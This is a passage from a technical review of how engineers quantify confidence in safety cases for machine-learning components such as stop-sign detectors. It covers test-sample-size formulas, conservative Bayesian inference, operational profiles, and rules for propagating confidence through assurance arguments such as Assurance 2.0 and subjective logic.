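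The requirements still need careful wording. One of them attaches a probability of 0.1 to "will not collide with the obstacle". Imrie and colleagues presumably mean that the probability of a collision must be at most 0.1, but read literally, the sentence could also mean that the vehicle only has to avoid the obstacle one time in ten. The requirements also don't specify how confident anyone must be that the vehicle meets them.

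### Tidy diagrams and weak evidence

A common worry about these diagrams is that they can look more convincing than their evidence justifies. A circle labelled "Test results" looks the same whether it refers to 26,393 images or 26. Templates add to the problem because a diagram looks finished once every placeholder is filled in.

The GSN standard states that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument, and Hawkins and colleagues make the same point about diagrams in general. They defend diagrams because a diagram makes an argument's structure easier to see, and so easier to criticize. One example in the standard has a main protection system developed to SIL 4 and a secondary one to SIL 2. A reader can see both claims and ask why those levels suit the hazards, and the developers may then have to add a justification.

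This defence depends on somebody asking. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) identifies confirmation bias as a weakness of current practice, along with safety cases written after the fact or treated as paperwork. Hawkins helped develop both assurance claim points and AMLAS, but argues that a better process will now do more good than new notations and tools. In that process, the people building the case look for ways the system may be unsafe. For the stop-sign detector, they could start by trying to describe a model that passes the 0.90 limit and still misses too many signs.

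## How much evidence a confidence level takes

The simplest evidence about a component's failure rate is a long run of tests that it passes. If it fails each test with probability $p$, and the tests are independent, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A longer run is therefore stronger evidence against a high failure rate.

### Failure-free testing

Suppose engineers want to claim a failure probability of at most $p$ and can accept a doubt of $x$. They need a run so long that a component worse than $p$ would complete it with a probability of at most $x$:

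$$(1-p)^n \le x$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln x}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, this is $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.9999$, or about 30,000 cases.

| Limit on the failure probability | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 34,500 |
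| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra test cases than lowering the limit on the failure rate. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence slightly more than doubles the number of test cases needed, while making the failure-rate limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

With 95% confidence of this kind, a component whose failure probability is above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). This is different from a 95% probability that the component meets the limit, because the formula ignores what people knew before the test.

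A good component can also fail the test by chance. Pai's sign detector is allowed to miss 2 signs in 10,000, and showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit takes about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign. A detector that misses only 1 sign in 20,000 would have a 47% chance of passing that test.

Engineers can reduce this risk by running a larger test and allowing some failures. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) describe a stop-sign recognizer that may miss at most 2 in 1,000 images, and they require 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. In a test of 100,000 images, a model exactly at the limit would miss about 200, so they accept the model only if it misses fewer than 149. Engineers have to fix the allowed number of failures before the test, because the stated confidence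 no longer holds if they keep testing until the result looks good.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

When a failure would be catastrophic, showing that it is rare enough takes more tests than anyone can run. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail on one in a billion ten-hour missions. If the system only just met that requirement, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years.

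Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. If each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would be 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, but 1.1 million years for one that receives ten a second. Thousands of computers can test a vision model on stored images at once, but somebody has to collect those images. If a single wrong answer were enough to cause the failure, a model that processes ten images per second would need about 100 trillion independent, labelled images to give 95% confidence that it meets the usual limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour.

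Developers could instead extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as they remove its faults. When Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program, the trend predicted that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the faults which cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

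They also calculated what someone with no prior knowledge could conclude from failure-free running. After $t$ hours without a failure, there is only a 50:50 chance of another $t$ hours without one. A system would therefore need to have run for a billion hours without failing to have a 50:50 chance of running for another billion.

The requirement is reasonable, because even at a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, Littlewood and Strigini estimate a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard notes that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

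### What earlier evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, for example from simulation results, analyses of the design, or experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with test results, but it normally needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation then finds the least favourable result consistent with them. Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea with their worst-case bounds on the probability of failure. Zhao and colleagues bound the confidence in a limit instead. Suppose an assessor has prior confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is no more than some ambitious goal $\varepsilon$, which is stricter than the limit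 $p$. After $n$ cases without failure, the confidence that the component meets the limit is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The worst case is that a component which meets the goal only just does so, while one that misses the goal is only slightly worse than the limit, and so has the best chance of slipping through the test. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives these numbers:

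| Prior confidence in the goal | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 | 76,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 | 64,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 52,300 |

Good prior evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed when the required confidence is 95%, but much less so at 99.9%. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more test cases than the failure-free formula gives, but gets an actual probability that the component meets the limit.

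For a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the final confidence depends almost entirely on the prior belief. Ten thousand hours without failure would raise a prior confidence of 90% to only about 90.0001%. The assessor would therefore have to be confident enough before the test began, and have good evidence for that confidence.

A convenient assumption can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) compare two ways of reaching 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor assumes that all failure probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely, 4,602 successes are enough. If the assessor keeps only a few of the beliefs implied by that assumption and takes the worst case for the rest, the number rises to 46,861. If one test fails,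 the totals become 9,229 and 52,320.

Engineers can also begin by claiming confidence in only a short period of operation. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), a new type of aircraft might make only 1,000 test flights before certification, while a successful type eventually makes tens of millions of flights. Nobody can justify confidence in all those flights beforehand, but the evidence may justify confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. If nothing goes wrong in that time, the experience helps to justify confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

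### When the tests do not match real use

All these calculations assume that the test cases are representative of real use. Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, argue that for tasks such as automated driving, nobody can fully describe how often each kind of input occurs. A simple error rate weights every test image equally, but some situations on the road are thousands of times more common than others. They call the unknown difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the "assurance gap".

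They trace the gap to the complexity of the surroundings and the task, to inaccurate or incomplete data, and to the model itself. A pedestrian detector has all three problems. Its developers cannot list everything that counts as a pedestrian, their images may leave out some pedestrians, and the network may respond unpredictably to people who were not in its training data.

Kläs and colleagues put a number on part of the gap. Their stop-sign recognizer is meant for public roads in Germany, but a car may cross into France, or the design of the signs may change. They assume that the model always fails outside its intended conditions, since nobody can test it on everything it might meet there. If it spends a share $q$ of its use in such conditions, and may fail with probability $L$ overall, then its failure probability inside the intended conditions can be at most

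$$\frac{L-q}{1-q}$$

This has the same form as Bloomfield and colleagues' limit on doubt, because both assume the worst about whatever the claim does not cover. With $L$ at 0.002 and $q$ at 0.0005, the test must support a limit of about 0.0015, so engineers could accept only about 105 misses in 100,000 images. If $q$ were above 0.002, the system would fail the requirement even with a perfect model. The value of $q$ comes partly from expert judgement, so the result is only as reliable as that estimate.

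### Wrong labels and missing details

A test can only reveal a failure if somebody knows the right answer. If a person labelling images overlooks a sign in the fog and the model misses it too, the test counts a success. Suppose wrong labels hide a share $h$ of all failures. Failures then show up with probability $p(1-h)$ instead of $p$, and the number of cases becomes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln x}{\ln\bigl(1-p(1-h)\bigr)}$$

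If the labels hide half the failures, engineers need 60,000 cases instead of 30,000. They can allow for this if they know $h$, but to find it they have to check the labels carefully, especially on images that are hard for both people and models. Burton and Herd warn that labelling errors can affect some kinds of input far more than others. Synthetic images come with correct labels, but engineers have to show that the images are realistic enough.

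For some components, nobody can observe the right answer. If a safety monitor makes a car brake, the car's safe stop does not show that braking was necessary. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) suggest using the recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, but the answer then depends on a simulation.

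They also show that a log can be misleading if it records failures without their type. Suppose two assessors start with the same beliefs about a monitor and both reach 95% confidence after a long run of successes, and then the monitor fails once. The first assessor, who knows only that it failed, can return to 95% after enough further successes, but for the second, who knows it was a false alarm, no number of further successes is enough. The assessors' beliefs put a lower limit on the total failure rate but not on the rate of each type of failure, so they allow for the possibility that a good monitor never raises false alarms. In that worst case, one false alarm proves the monitor is not good. The first assessor's recovery is therefore too optimistic, even though the calculation was meant to be cautious. The second assessor could return to 95% given evidence that even a good monitor sometimes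 raises false alarms.

### Rare conditions

A single failure rate can also hide a weakness in rare conditions. If 1 in 1,000 drives is in snow, a test of 30,000 independent drives includes about 30 snowy ones. If all 30 succeed, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability in snow is below about 10%.

One approach is to estimate failures separately in each region of the possible inputs and weight them by how often each region occurs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built an early version of this for classifiers. They divide the inputs into regions so small that everything in a region should have the same label, such as one image with slight variations. They then estimate how likely each region is in real use, sample variations within it, and measure what share the model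 gets wrong. The probability of misclassifying a random input is

$$\Pr(\text{misclassification}) = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

where $w_i$ is the probability of region $i$ and $u_i$ is the share of wrong answers within it. The weights together form the operational profile, a description of how people will use the system.

An example with three invented and much larger regions shows the effect of the weights:

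| Conditions | Share of inputs | Misclassified | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.01% | 0.9 in 10,000 |
| Rain | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| Fog at dusk | 0.1% | 20% | 2.0 in 10,000 |

The total is about 4 in 10,000, and half of it comes from conditions that make up a thousandth of the inputs. An unweighted average of the three error rates would be 6.7%.

Most researchers who study robustness check whether any small change to an image can make the network misclassify it. Dong and colleagues consider it more useful to measure the share of small changes that do so, because almost every network has some weak spot and some risk is acceptable in every application. Their measure also counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the label, even when the network gives it consistently. They compared their measure with a common score based on the smallest change that causes an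 error, and concluded that the two measure different things. In case studies, they applied the method to simulated underwater vehicles, a physical ground vehicle and a healthcare application, and showed that engineers can carry out every step from a hazard analysis to a probability for the model.

The accuracy of that probability depends mostly on the operational profile, which Burton and Herd think nobody can fully know for an open environment like a road. The division into regions also rests on the assumption that similar inputs have the same correct label. Dong and colleagues think their estimates could serve as the prior evidence that Zhao and colleagues' method needs. An approximate estimate is enough for that purpose if the assessor treats it cautiously.

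A more recent method from Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, uses conditions that people can recognize, such as rain at night with high winds. For each combination, it records how well the evidence supports the claim and how much uncertainty remains. The uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{W}{r+W}$$

where $r$ is the number of observations and $W$ is normally 2 when there are two possible outcomes. With no observations the uncertainty is 1, with 18 it is 0.1, and with 1,998 it is 0.001. The method then weights the results by how likely each situation is. Applied to an object detector trained on driving images, it revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate concealed. Engineers still have to choose the conditions, and the method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each one. If glare matters and nobody included it, the averages within each situation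 will hide its effect.

### Tests that depend on each other

The failure-free formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 cases, and who wants to claim a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the assessor has even a small doubt about independence, each success at first increases confidence in this claim, but after enough successes, further ones reduce it.

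A system that fails once in 100,000 cases should eventually fail in testing. If it handles many millions of cases without a failure, the assessor has to suspect that the tests are easier than real use or that the test software misses failures. A system with a much higher failure rate could also pass tests with either flaw.

Confidence does not fall in this way if the system might have no faults, because a faultless system would never fail either, but it still has a ceiling. Suppose the assessor gives a 70% chance that the system is faultless and a 10% chance that successes and failures tend to come in runs. However long the testing continues without a failure, the worst-case confidence approaches

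$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.1} = 87.5\%$$

Confidence can reach 95% only if the assessor's doubt about independence is below about 3.7%. Developers of learned models normally cannot argue that their model is faultless, so the falling curve applies to them.

A few isolated failures can help, because they show that the tests can detect failures. In some of Salako and Zhao's examples, confidence can approach certainty only if the system has failed at least once. But each failure requires much more testing before an assessor can accept the claim.

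### After retraining

Developers often retrain a model after it fails. The new version may answer any input differently, including those the old one got right, so the old test results no longer apply to it. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software: there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Engineers can rerun the old test on the new model, but if they used the failures from that test to guide the retraining, the result will look too good.

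Discarding every old result may be too strict. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give old evidence partial credit if there are reasons to think the new situation is no worse. In their example, a car has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. They assume 80% confidence that its failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, confidence that its summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios have about the same effect as 120 summer ones, and more winter driving adds less and less.

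The car does not change in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Weather records can support the belief that summer is no worse than winter. For a retrained model, engineers would need evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Getting that evidence may require a large new test.

### Evidence that is not statistical

The case for a learned component therefore also needs evidence from outside the test results. Burton and Herd include in this evidence how developers selected the data, how well the data cover the known difficult conditions, whether training and test data are independent, and how accurate the labels are. None of this supports a particular failure rate, but the measured rate depends on it.

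Analysis can sometimes cover more variations than anyone could test. For a given image, formal verification can prove that no change below a certain size alters the model's answer. However, each proof covers only variations of the chosen image, and the method becomes impractical for large networks. Engineers may also be able to make the claim easier to support. Burton and Herd suggest requiring a car to detect all obstacles, human or not, so that nobody has to define exactly what a pedestrian is.

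A good development process is evidence too, but Littlewood and Strigini show how little a short record proves. If a method has succeeded on all $n$ of its previous projects, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

If ten earlier products all met their targets, the calculation gives the next one an 11/12 chance of meeting its target, and so about an 8% chance of missing it. The calculation also assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful for a new kind of model. Littlewood and Strigini expected a good record combined with a long failure-free test to justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

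## Calculating confidence through the argument

Assessors calculate confidence one step at a time, from the evidence up to the top claim. Their methods differ mainly in how they combine confidence in several claims that support the same claim.

### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

Suppose a claim is true whenever all its subclaims are true. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their individual probabilities, so

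$$\text{conf}(\text{parent}) \ge \prod_i \text{conf}(\text{subclaim}_i)$$

The product is only a lower limit because the parent claim could also be true for some other reason.

If the subclaims might depend on each other, engineers can add up the doubts instead. The parent claim can be false only if at least one subclaim is false, and the probability of that is never more than the sum of the individual doubts:

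$$\text{doubt}(\text{parent}) \le \min\Bigl(1,\ \sum_i \text{doubt}(\text{subclaim}_i)\Bigr)$$

Both rules give very low results for large arguments:

| Claims at the bottom | Confidence in each | Top claim, multiplying confidences | Top claim, adding doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 99% | 61% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 0% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 50 | 95% | 8% | 0% |
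| 100 | 95% | 0.6% | 0% |

If confidence is multiplied across claims, an argument with 100 claims at the bottom would need about 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% at the top. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also argues that typical arguments are large enough for small doubts to add up to a significant one.

If an argument needs all 100 claims and each is separately doubtful, the low figure is correct. But engineers often include a second claim to make up for a weakness in the first, and neither rule allows for that. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby used both rules and pointed out that only the numbers at the bottom affect the result, however the argument above them is arranged, and that removing evidence can even increase the calculated confidence. If testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and analysis gives 90%, the product is 85.5%, but deleting the analysis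 raises the result to 95%. In August 2025, they added a note saying that they no longer recommended either rule for general use, and they published replacements that December.

### Logic first, then defeaters, then numbers

The new rules are part of Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2020. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that earlier calculations often went wrong because they used a single number to show both whether an argument made sense and how strong it was. Assurance 2.0 assesses these separately and calculates confidence last.

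Reviewers first check that each step is deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and the sideclaim are true. If the subclaims only suggest the parent claim, something is missing, and the gap could hide a safety flaw. In the sign detector's argument, the missing claim was that the images were independent. Authors can use only six kinds of step, such as dividing a claim by hazard, making a vague claim precise, or calculating one quantity from others. This limit makes it easier to see which sideclaim a step needs. Software can check that the parts of the argument connect properly, but people have to judge whether each part is true.

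The reviewers then look for defeaters, some of which show that the evidence is too weak or is barely relevant to the claim, while others contradict the claim directly. Until somebody refutes a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim that relies on that claim count as unsupported. Even a confirmed defeater normally leaves the claim unsupported rather than false. If fog makes the network miss a sign in several images in a row, the step from images to signs fails, but that does not prove that the component misses too many signs. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false.

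Assessors calculate confidence only for arguments that have passed both checks. The result can show which parts of an argument are weak, or whether cheaper evidence would be enough for a less critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby said the absolute values from their earlier rules meant little and the purpose was to compare arguments.

### A first number for the evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between a measured claim, which states what was measured, and a useful claim, which states what the measurement means for the system. For example, a measured claim might be "The network missed 10% of the test images", and the corresponding useful claim "The network misses at most 12.4% of images on real taxiways". Most of the doubt is usually in the step from the measured claim to the useful one.

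One example comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, but these figures came only from planes that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that planes hit in the engines were less likely to return, and advised armouring the engines even though the returning planes had fewer holes there. Test images can mislead in the same way if engineers keep only those that are clear enough to label.

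Evidence should also be able to distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure of this is

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

where $P(E \mid C)$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $P(E \mid \neg C)$ is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good detector passes a test 95% of the time and a bad one passes 90% of the time. The ratio is about 1.06 and its logarithm is close to zero, so passing the test says almost nothing about which kind of detector it is. If a bad detector passes only 1% of the time, the ratio is 95.

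Once the reviewers have accepted the evidence, they carry $P(C \mid E)$ up the argument. This is the probability that the useful claim is true given the evidence. It can be high simply because the reviewers already believed the claim, which is why the ratio matters.

### Two kinds of evidence for one claim

The new method treats every reason a claim might be false as a concern and estimates how much of the total concern each subclaim removes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, which is code that should never run but that a fault might trigger. Engineers test the program and use static analysis, which examines the code without running it.

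If the two methods fail independently, a concern remains only if both of them miss it, so the doubts multiply:

$$\text{doubt}(\text{parent}) = \prod_i \text{doubt}(\text{subclaim}_i)$$

If testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and static analysis gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence in the claim.

That result depends on a sideclaim that the two methods are diverse and independent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result of every step by the confidence in its sideclaim. With 90% confidence in this sideclaim, the result falls to about 89.5%.

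This is less than the 95% from testing alone, so adding the static analysis seems to have done harm. Bloomfield and Rushby take the result to show that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful. But the drop occurs because the rule gives no credit at all if the sideclaim is false. If the only doubt is about independence, the tests should still justify 95% confidence. Weighting the two possibilities gives

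$$0.9 \times 99.5\% + 0.1 \times 95\% \approx 99\%$$

Giving no credit makes sense if a false sideclaim would undermine both methods, as it would if the engineers had tested and analysed the wrong version of the program. Assessors therefore need to know what a sideclaim covers before they multiply by their confidence in it.

Independence is also hard to show for learned components. If the same people labelled two test sets, they may have overlooked the same signs in fog in both, even if the sets look diverse. With 49% confidence from each of two sources, the rule gives 74%. The true figure could be from 49%, if the sources remove the same concerns, to 98%, if they remove completely different ones. If engineers do not know how far the sources overlap, the safe choice is the higher of the individual confidences.

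### Separate hazards

Subclaims can also deal with different parts of the problem. If an argument divides a claim by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby weight the confidence in each part by its share of the risk:

$$\text{conf}(\text{parent}) = \sum_i \text{weight}_i \times \text{conf}(\text{subclaim}_i)$$

In their example, the third part covers all remaining cases, such as both hazards occurring together:

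| Part | Share of the risk | Confidence in its subclaim | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 alone | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Hazard 2 alone | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Other cases | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| **Total** | 100% | | 90.5% |

They are 99% confident in the sideclaim that these parts cover everything without overlapping, which reduces the total to 89.6%.

The weights bring risk into the calculation itself, whereas under the other rules a minor hazard and a deadly one count equally. They also show where more evidence would help most. Raising the confidence for hazard 1 from 90% to 95% adds 3 percentage points to the total, while the same improvement for the other cases adds 0.5 points.

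The 90.5% total is the probability that the system copes with one dangerous situation picked at random, if the chance of picking each kind of situation equals its share of the risk. The engineers' confidence that the system copes with everything is a different figure, and it cannot exceed 80% because they are only 80% confident that the system copes with the other cases.

A weighted sum can also hide a serious weakness. If the engineers had no confidence at all in the claim about the other cases, the total would still be

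$$54\% + 28.5\% + 0\% = 82.5\%$$

A project that required 80% confidence would accept this system. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers should reject such a claim when they check the logic, before anyone calculates a total. But a lenient reviewer might accept a claim that deserves only 50% confidence, and the total would then be 87.5%.

A severe failure can account for a small share of the risk. The share depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, so a rare fatal crash can have the same weight as frequent minor injuries. A severe failure therefore needs its own confidence threshold, based on its own risk level. For the pedestrian detector in town, engineers should check the claim about missed pedestrians against the confidence required for ASIL D, and confidence in the claim about false alarms should not make up for a shortfall.

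### The choice of rule

Subclaims may also build on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, where the top claim is that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company has to detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise its safety case, and then take the system offline. The estimated confidences in these steps are 48%, 81% and 56%. Because each assumes that the earlier steps have worked, multiplying them is exactly right, and gives about 22% confidence in the top claim. Adding the doubts would give zero confidence, because they total more than 100%.

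For three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, Bloomfield and Rushby compare the results of the different rules:

| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and they may depend on each other | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the second and third once the earlier ones hold | 76.1% |
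| They cover separate parts with equal weight | Average the confidences | 85% |
| They cover separate parts with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Take the weighted sum | 86.5% |
| They remove largely the same concerns | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| They remove concerns independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The results range from 55% to 99.7%, even though the evidence barely changes. A developer who wants a high number therefore has a reason to describe the evidence as diverse. Reviewers should ask for a justification of the rule and calculate what the confidence would be if that justification were wrong.

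### Bayesian networks

When the dependencies are too complicated for any of these rules, engineers can draw a Bayesian network, with arrows from each quantity to those it influences and a probability table for each quantity. The assurance diagram doesn't show these dependencies, so someone has to work them out separately.

Bloomfield and Rushby model a program, its specification and its test oracle, which determines whether a test result is correct. For an image classifier, the oracle is the set of labels. A mistake in the specification makes errors more likely in both the program and the oracle, and a bad oracle is more likely to let a faulty program pass.

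With the invented probabilities that Bloomfield and Rushby list, a faulty program has about a 14% chance of passing its tests. The chance falls to about 8% if engineers begin testing only after judging the specification testable, which makes a correct oracle more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby give 33% and 13%, but the 33% cannot be right, because in their table a faulty program never has more than a 30% chance of passing. They say that their inputs are unrealistic and that working out how the parts depend on each other is more useful than the result.

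### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A confidence of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly divided or that there isn't any. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting assessors assign some of their belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. For instance, a noisy sensor might show only that a traffic light is "red or yellow". Many rules have been proposed for combining such beliefs, which Bloomfield and Rushby see as a sign that researchers have not settled the details.

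The language *Certus* (2025) represents confidence with fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership. An operator at each step of the argument combines the values from the steps below it. Assessors can also enter a value directly partway up the argument, which saves work in large cases but ignores all the evidence below that point.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use subjective logic, which combines ideas from probability and evidence theory. They express each opinion about a goal, assumption or piece of evidence as belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. If $r$ observations support a claim and $s$ count against it, then

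$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

$W$ is usually 2, as in the CUBICS method. With no observations, the opinion is $(0, 0, 1)$. With 49 observations for and 49 against, it is $(0.49, 0.49, 0.02)$, so missing evidence and conflicting evidence give different opinions. An opinion also has a base rate, the probability assumed without any evidence, which is often 0.5.

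Each link in a GSN diagram then corresponds to an operator:

| Situation in the diagram | Operator |
|---|---|
| One element supports a goal | Conditional deduction |
| A goal needs all its subgoals | Multiplication |
| Any one subgoal is enough | Co-multiplication, the equivalent of a logical "or" |
| Independent sources support the same goal | Cumulative fusion, which reduces the uncertainty |
| Dependent sources support the same goal | Averaging fusion |
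| A goal relies on an assumption | Keep the goal conditional, or use conditional deduction to include the doubt about the assumption |

Conditional deduction needs two further opinions for each link, one on how likely the conclusion is if the supporting claim is true and one on how likely it is if that claim is false. A confidence argument at an assurance claim point could supply both.

Herd and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small argument whose top goal depends on two subgoals. The first is that hazard 1 has been mitigated, which is supported by one piece of evidence and a goal that is not yet developed. The second is met if at least one of two mitigation measures works. For every link, they assume that the conclusion is false if its support is false. If the support is true, they assign the conclusion a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05.

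| Element | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about hazard 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Evidence about the first measure | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evidence about the second measure | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First subgoal | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Second subgoal | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Top goal** | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The top goal has much more uncertainty than disbelief, so the main problem is a lack of knowledge rather than evidence of danger. A single confidence value of 74% would not show this.

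Large arguments remain a problem. Every link adds some uncertainty, so belief in the top goal would reach only 0.86 even if all three pieces of evidence were perfect, and a longer argument would add more uncertainty. The multiplication and cumulative fusion operators also assume that the opinions come from separate sources of evidence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue, for example when several metrics come from the same data set. Someone also has to supply two opinions for every link, so the work grows with the size of the argument.

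Unlike the weighted sum over hazards, multiplying confidence across subgoals ignores how serious each one is. Herd and colleagues tell engineers to revise the argument until the confidence is satisfactory, but do not say what values are satisfactory. A project using the method would need to set a minimum belief for each goal based on its risk level, and probably a maximum disbelief, since evidence of danger should worry an assessor more than missing evidence.

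### True, false or uncertain

Hafver and colleagues avoid numbers altogether. They object that a number does not reveal how much its author knew, and that this information is lost as the number moves up the argument. In their method, each claim is true, false or uncertain. An assessor may call a claim at the bottom true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which takes four things:

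- There is enough representative evidence, it points consistently one way, and somebody has looked for evidence against the claim.
- The interpretation of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial.
- The source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or another trusted party has verified the evidence.
- The methods are recognized and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

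If the knowledge falls short, assessors can still treat the claim as an assumption, provided somebody can enforce it or would notice if it stopped being true. Otherwise the claim is uncertain.

The values then move up the argument. A claim takes the value of its supporting argument if the justification for that step is true. If the justification is false or uncertain, the claim is uncertain, whatever the supporting argument's value.

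In the crack-detection example, the supporting argument is true because the tool matched experts on the same photographs. The justification, that experts do about as well with photographs as on site, is uncertain because they might find more cracks in person. The claim that the tool matches a close-up inspection is therefore uncertain too.

One assumption in the example is that the photographs cover at least as much of the structure as the planned close-up inspection would, and the engineers can check this whenever they use the tool.

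The rule also avoids a mistake in the other direction. Suppose the tool did worse than the experts on the photographs. If engineers joined the test result and the justification with "and", the top claim would be false. The right answer is "uncertain", because the tool could still be as good as a close-up inspection if experts miss more cracks on site than they do in photographs.

Hafver and colleagues point out that someone could turn their rule into a formula:

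$$P(C) = P(A)P(B) + 0.5\,(1-P(B))$$

Here $A$ is the supporting argument, $B$ is the justification, and 0.5 stands for complete ignorance. With the earlier figures for testing and static analysis, the formula gives about 94.5%, while Bloomfield and Rushby's rule gave 89.5%. They advise against using the formula because it would suggest more precision than the assessors' knowledge supports.

The method's main weakness is that it does not show how much an uncertainty matters. A small doubt about a minor failure and a large doubt about a fatal one can both leave the top claim uncertain. Hafver and colleagues reply that nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties, and that engineers should treat an uncertain result as a reason to refine it. This standard is demanding for a learned component, because its developers expect some doubts to remain. Hafver and colleagues had not yet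 tested the method on real cases.

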